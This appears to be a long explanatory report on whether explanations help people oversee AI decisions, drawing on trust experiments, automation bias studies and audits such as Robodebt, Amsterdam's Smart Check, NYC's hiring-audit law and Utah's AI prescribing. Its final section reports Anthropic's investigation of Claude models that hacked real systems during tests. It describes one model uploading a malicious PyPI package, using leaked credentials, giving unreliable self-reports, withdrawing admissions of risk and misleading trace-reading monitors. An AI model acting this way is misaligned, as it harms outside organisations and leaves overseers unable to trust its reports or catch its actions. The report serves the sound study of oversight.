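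A study of court rulings found larger effects. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a 7-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation.

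The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling respected, because an explanation signals that the court takes their concerns seriously. This is a good reason to explain decisions, but it also suggests that an explanation can increase trust without being accurate.

Neither experiment could test whether the explanations were accurate, because Henning and Langenbach wrote theirs for invented cases, with no working system behind them, and participants in the court study judged an imagined ruling. A real applicant, with money at stake and her own payslips to hand, might be harder to satisfy. The drop in intended appeals is welcome if the decisions are right, but if they are wrong, fewer of the mistakes will come to light.

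### Trust in inaccurate explanations

In other experiments, people received explanations that did not match how the system worked. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people played hiring managers and chose between pairs of candidates. They made 20 choices without AI, 20 with its advice, and 20 more without it. The supposed AI systematically favoured either men or women. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example, that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education had been better. These explanations cited qualifications, although gender had determined the advice.

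Participants followed the AI's advice 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only 8 of the 294 noticed the gender bias. Reported trust did not differ significantly between people who saw explanations and people who did not. After the AI was removed, people who had seen only its recommendations kept favouring the same gender, but those who had also seen explanations unexpectedly tended to favour the other. This second group apparently reacted against the advice without being able to say what was wrong with it. Their reaction would not help an employer, because it replaces one bias with another.

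People also struggle to tell which explanations come from the system's own reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people a language model's answers to exam problems and asked whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI reached each one. Participants said yes in 56.5% of cases when the text was the model's raw reasoning trace, and in 83% when it was an argument written afterwards by a different model. A vendor that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore choose the text less connected to the decision.

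### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when it conflicts with one's own judgement. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how far people follow racially biased hiring recommendations. The 528 participants were American volunteers recruited online through Prolific, and most had little or no hiring experience. They had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates had similarly strong work histories, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

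Without AI advice, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs picked a White majority about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When Wilson and colleagues tested a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked résumés, participants favoured White candidates at about the same rate as the AI did. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices in some conditions.

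The four candidates were about equally good, so a participant who looked at one shortlist had little reason to object to the advice. The results therefore show how easily reviewers pass on a bias, but not that they would accept an obviously bad candidate. The experiment also did not compare advice with and without explanations.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the applicants in each pair. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done a sum-solving task and played a lending game. Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and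 nationality or a "generic" AI that used both.

The professionals who used the generic AI could see its bias. A LIME explanation of each recommendation showed plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, such as two pluses for "Male" and two minuses for "Female". The researchers also told participants that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed its advice as readily as other professionals followed the fair AI's.

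Everyone who received advice also received these explanations, so the professionals might have discriminated more without them. They earned more if their chosen applicant did well, so anyone who believed the AI predicted performance had a financial reason to follow its advice. Inattention may therefore not be the main reason they followed it. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A banker can learn from an explanation that gender affected the advice, but the lender has to tell her that she may reject it for that reason.

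The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. But earlier research cited by Henning and Langenbach found that oversight makes automated decisions seem fairer. A banker's signature can therefore reassure an applicant without making the decision less biased.

### Catching wrong answers

Experiments in 2021 had already given reasons to doubt that explanations help reviewers catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that same year that explanations made people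 agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same for language models in 2025, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, including raw traces. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

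| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, which supports a milder conclusion than Palod and colleagues' claim that traces are persuasive but not informative. Only showing people arguments on both sides noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had 25 people and each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements.

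If the same rates applied to a lender whose system gets 50 of 1,000 files wrong, reviewers would catch about 23 of the 50 mistakes with or without the trace. With the trace, they would wrongly overrule about 139 fewer of the 950 correct decisions. In practice, people who work with a system that is usually right would probably accept far more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

People also miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers planted a flaw in most of the texts and asked the workers whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the text skipped an important premise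 or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none. Readers who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as those who read a sound text.

A confident tone made readers less careful. They reported errors in 50% of texts that used words such as "might" and "perhaps", compared with 41% of texts that used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". This may matter for reasoning summaries, which can leave out hedges that appear in the raw trace.

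Some of the omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to state, so people may notice serious gaps more often than the 39% figure suggests. But the researchers asked these readers to look for an error, which a busy banker may not do. An unmentioned bias is probably even harder to notice, because it may not leave a gap in the argument.

Language models had the same weakness when Park and colleagues asked them to check the texts. When asked a general question, the models found 31% of omissions. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79% without causing more false alarms. With a prompt aimed at omissions, the models found 90% but also flagged half of the flawless texts. A lender could give its reviewers a list of what every explanation must cover, such as income, debts and time in the job, though Park and colleagues did not test such prompts on people.

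### The cost of checking

Defenders of explanations reply that many of these experiments used explanations that were no easier to check than the task itself. A reviewer benefits from an explanation if checking it takes less effort than redoing the work. Suppose a banker needs 20 minutes to rebuild a loan file from the original documents. If the explanation lists each debt with its line in the credit record, she can check the total in two minutes and would see that a car payment is listed twice. If the explanation is only that the applicant's finances "raise concerns", she has to redo the file or take the advice on trust. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer.

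According to Wilson and colleagues, a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations were more valuable on difficult tasks. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI's answer. The table gives the share of answers that participants judged correctly.

| Before seeing the AI's answer, the participant | No explanation | Reasoning summary | Raw trace | Arguments for and against |
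|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might have solved it with more time | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

Explanations did not help people who already knew the answer. People who would have needed time to work it out did much better with a trace or with arguments on both sides, which fits the argument that explanations help by saving effort. Explanations also helped people who could not solve the problem and presumably could not check the steps. The reason for this is less clear, but they may have noticed signs of trouble in the text. Across all the problems, participants who found a trace unhelpful accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, while those who found it helpful accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. A muddled trace may therefore be a useful warning that a tidy summary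 could remove. The groups in this comparison were small, so the result is tentative and needs further testing.

The experiments on biased advice count against the argument that explanations help when they are easy to check, or at least show that easy checking is not enough. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study could see at a glance the two pluses beside "Male", but they followed the advice anyway. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, a participant could easily confirm that the rejected candidate had the weaker education, but this would not have revealed the gender bias, which was visible only across many pairs. Making an explanation easy to check helps people find errors inside a single file, such as a wrong total, but not a pattern across files.

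Developers can make traces easier to check. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format in which language models write their reasoning as separate steps, each containing everything a reader needs to verify it. A reader can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, correct a mistake, and have the model continue from there. On mathematical problems, the models did about as well with this format as with ordinary reasoning, and users rated it more useful and easier to use. But these ratings are weak evidence that people catch more mistakes, because Palod and colleagues' participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that did not help them reject wrong answers.

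Most people also have little practice at reading traces. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that ordinary users have no established way to inspect them, partly because popular products hide the steps. Links to source documents could help a banker more than further reasoning would, but only if she opens them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the support is weak. It adds that "cognitive forcing", such as making a reviewer commit to a decision before she sees the AI's, may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort.

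That extra effort uses up some of the time the AI saves, so a lender needs to know whether its bankers catch enough mistakes to justify the effort. The office manager can test this by mixing files with known errors in with the real ones and counting how many of the flawed files the bankers send back, with and without the explanation on the screen.

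## Audits and failures of systems in use

A lender that plants errors in its files can test its bankers only on faults it already knows about. Governments and companies have found other faults after their systems went into use, through complaints, court cases, audits and requests for records. Officials could read some of these systems in full, so opacity cannot have been the only cause of failure.

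### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover welfare overpayments, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims above 500,000.

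The robodebt scheme relied on income averaging. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes how the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with the benefits they had received each fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without regular full-time hours.

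Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each fortnight on benefits. It sends her a debt notice for A$5,200, although she was entitled to every payment.

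Any official could have done Robodebt's averaging on paper. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in its preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's overview of the findings, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year.

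Officials would have learned nothing new from a perfect explanation of the software's reasoning, because it would have repeated the formula, but the explanation could have helped the people who received the debts. A student who knew that the software had averaged her income could have replied with payslips showing when she earned it.

The Robodebt Royal Commission had more trouble reconstructing the officials' reasoning than the software's. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that there was so little direct evidence of what happened that the commission had to draw heavily on emails, briefs and other documents.

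### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model that selected social assistance applications for further investigation. The city chose an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends for decisions like these. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained the model on historical data, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected.

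The model was an "explainable boosting machine", according to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* in the technology newsletter The Digital Speaker. Much like a points table, this kind of model gives each fact about an applicant its own score and adds up the scores, but the score can follow a curve instead of rising by a fixed amount. An official can plot the curves and see exactly how each fact raised or lowered the total.

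The bias changed between testing and use:

| Stage | Bias found | Evidence | What the city did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Against migrants and men | The city's own comparison of groups | Reweighted the training data |
| Pilot with real applications | Against Dutch nationals and women | Results for real applicants | Dropped the system |

The Digital Speaker is the source for which groups the model was biased against, and stronger sources confirm parts of its account. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes ethnic bias in the early tests, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms that the pilot was biased against women. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model did no better than the city's caseworkers.

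Reading the curves alone could not have revealed these biases, because the model's criteria did not include sensitive attributes such as sex, so no curve would show a penalty for women. The city had to compare results for men and women to find one. Suppose 200 men and 200 women submit applications with nothing wrong in them, and the model selects 40 of the men and 60 of the women. Its error rate is then 20% for men and 30% for women, even though every step of the calculations is visible.

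Reweighting gives some past cases more influence on the model than others. It can balance the groups in the old data, but new applicants may differ from the old ones, and a correction for nationality may shift errors onto another group. Either problem could explain the reversal in Amsterdam, though the published accounts don't establish the cause. The readable model was probably more useful at this point, because staff could check which of the 15 data points had added most to the scores of wrongly selected women.

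Outsiders know about the reversal because the city answered a public records request. It gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported the reporting. Other governments had less to release. Lighthouse Reports says in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

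### Counting systems in Australia

Robodebt and Smart Check prove that a readable system can be unlawful or biased. They don't establish how often this happens or whether an opaque system would have done worse, since nobody ran an opaque version of either. Both cases are also unusual. Robodebt harmed so many people that it led to a royal commission, and Amsterdam tested Smart Check and kept the results, whereas bias in a model that nobody tests may never be documented.

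Calculating a failure rate would require a list of the systems in use, which the public cannot easily compile. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined 23 government agencies that have legal power to automate decisions. The OAIC tested whether a member of the public could learn from simple searches of an agency's website that it automates decisions. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, came out on 21 January 2026, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's note *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

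| What the agency published about automated decisions | Agencies |
|---|---|
| A statement that it uses them | 4 (17%) |
| A reference to them, without confirming that it uses them | 9 (39%) |
| Nothing | 10 (43%) |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automated decisions. Four disclosed that they used automated decisions but did not make clear how. The other 19 may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with the legal power to automate decisions may not use it. The reviewers did not ask the agencies, but they found outside evidence that two of the 19 probably do automate decisions.

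One agency stated that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but it left readers unaware that software was making decisions. The OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every type of automation, including simple calculators.

Most of the Australian government's automated decisions come from relatively simple rules, according to the Attorney-General's Department, as quoted by the OAIC. An agency could explain such a system by publishing the rules. The Robodebt commission recommended roughly this in 2023, calling for agencies to publish plain-language explanations on their websites and open the underlying rules and algorithms to independent experts. More than two years later, a person looking for an explanation would often have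 been unable to learn that automation was involved.

### New York City's bias-audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has arranged a bias audit and given the required notices, as the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* explains. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The audit must have been done within the year before the tool is used, according to the department's slides for auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

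Auditors compare groups' selection rates using the impact ratio. They do not need the tool's reasoning to do this, but the result is narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender, and measure only whether outcomes differ. They could therefore miss a tool that rejected most disabled candidates.

The larger problem has been finding out who uses such tools. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors looked at 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Although the 17 breaches are unproven, the difference is too large to be explained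 by a few borderline cases.

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list other weaknesses, including inconsistent handling of complaints and inadequate review of the bias audits. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

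An employer that has posted no audit could be breaking the law, exempt from it, or hiring without AI, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, so an employer whose recruiters glance at every score may conclude that its tool is exempt. Other employers have stopped using the tools, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some did so before the city had enforced the law. Better explanations from the tools would not help an inspector distinguish these cases, but a requirement to register every tool might.

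### Automated recruitment in Britain

Between March 2025 and January 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about how they hire. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, and so need more safeguards than they appear to have.

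Many of these employers had believed that a person was involved, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The ICO found that this involvement often had no real influence on the outcome, the same issue that led to the Uber fine. The employers could have seen this from information they already had, by counting how often a recruiter changed the software's result. They didn't need to know how the software reached that result.

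The ICO also wants employers to involve people consistently. If recruiters read rejected applications in one branch but not in another, two equally good candidates can get different results from the same software, and an audit of the software alone would miss this.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. Firms with more to hide were probably less willing to talk, so the findings may understate the problem. They do not give a reliable percentage for British employers in general.

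In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO tells employers to test regularly for biased outputs. It suggests asking developers about their own tests and considering monthly bias reviews as good practice. It also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably automating decisions about candidates, and says they have committed to act on its recommendations.

A monthly review may cover too few candidates to show whether a gap between groups is due to chance. Suppose software screens 200 men and 200 women in a month and passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.8, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance in nearly a quarter of months if the software treated men and women alike. If the same rates continue for a year, the software passes 600 of 2,400 men and 480 of 2,400 women, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only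 about 3 times in 100,000. An employer that judged each month separately could dismiss the gap twelve times in a row, so it should also keep a running total.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has arranged for doctors to check an AI system from its first day of use. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began prescribing acne medication without a doctor. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot excludes severe acne, oral medicines and patients with certain risks, such as pregnancy, as Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports.

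Physicians review the AI's prescriptions less closely in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them each week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, HealthDay reports.

A first stage with no serious mistakes would be only modest evidence of safety. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 had one. The later samples can also miss rare mistakes. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 were dangerous, a random check of 100 would have only about a 41% chance of including any of the five. Patients' reports therefore matter more as checks become less frequent. The company must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours, according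 to Cybernews. It also sends monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Nolla must also report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians. The company Doctronic ran an earlier pilot in Utah. In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewing a prescription in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also lean towards it, as reviewers did in the experiments on automation bias. Utah could measure this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's recommendation.

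None of these checks requires the AI's reasoning, because a physician can compare the prescription with the photographs and the medical history. The reasoning might help explain a run of mistakes once the checks have found one. No results from Nolla's pilot yet show whether the checks work. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) writes in its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the arrangement is not an endorsement of the product, and that patients who suffer physical harm keep their remedies under any laws the office has not waived.

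### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Few administrators will have records as full as Anthropic's.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching its transcripts for signs of internet access. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set that contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity.

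In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its access credentials, and the model used these to enter a security company's live database.

Investigators used four kinds of evidence to find out why:

| Evidence | How Anthropic used it | Main weakness |
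|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning traces and actions | Read what the model wrote before each action | Models do not put everything into words |
| Follow-up questions | Stopped the transcript partway and asked the model about its situation | The answers changed with the wording |
| Edited reruns | Changed the evidence in the transcript and let the model continue | The edited situation may not match the real one |
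| Internal activity | Translated the network's activity into words with two tools | One tool can invent content, and the other gives only scores for single words |

Anthropic reached the wrong conclusion about three incidents by relying only on its models' reasoning traces. Its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

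Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its trace at only about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to recognise the evidence, but its reading had become biased during the task.

Next, the investigators returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload and made it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of traces in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share of runs in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%. If the model had been going ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often. Only an unambiguous message that the target was a live machine on the public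 internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and measurements of its internal activity only weakly suggested a mismatch with its words, so these results don't show that it was lying. Its self-reports were still unreliable. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

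In Anthropic's tests, the trace also misled new monitors that read reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake, but they caught the other main incidents. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

In another incident, the trace pointed to the right problem. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. The investigators tested this explanation by rerunning the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead significantly less often.

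Anthropic says it still trusts traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them and reruns are sensitive to how investigators set them up. But its July mistake came from assuming the traces were accurate, which is a good reason to give reruns more weight when investigating what caused an action. Even with all these records and its own training data, the company could not identify a single root cause. It was also investigating its own product, and has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

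The models in these incidents worked for 10 hours or more on hacking tasks, so the percentages can't be applied to loan decisions, but the method is more transferable. If a reasoning summary gives a doubtful payslip as the reason for a refusal, the office manager can replace the payslip with one that the employer has verified and rerun the whole file. If the system refuses just as often, the payslip probably didn't decide the case.
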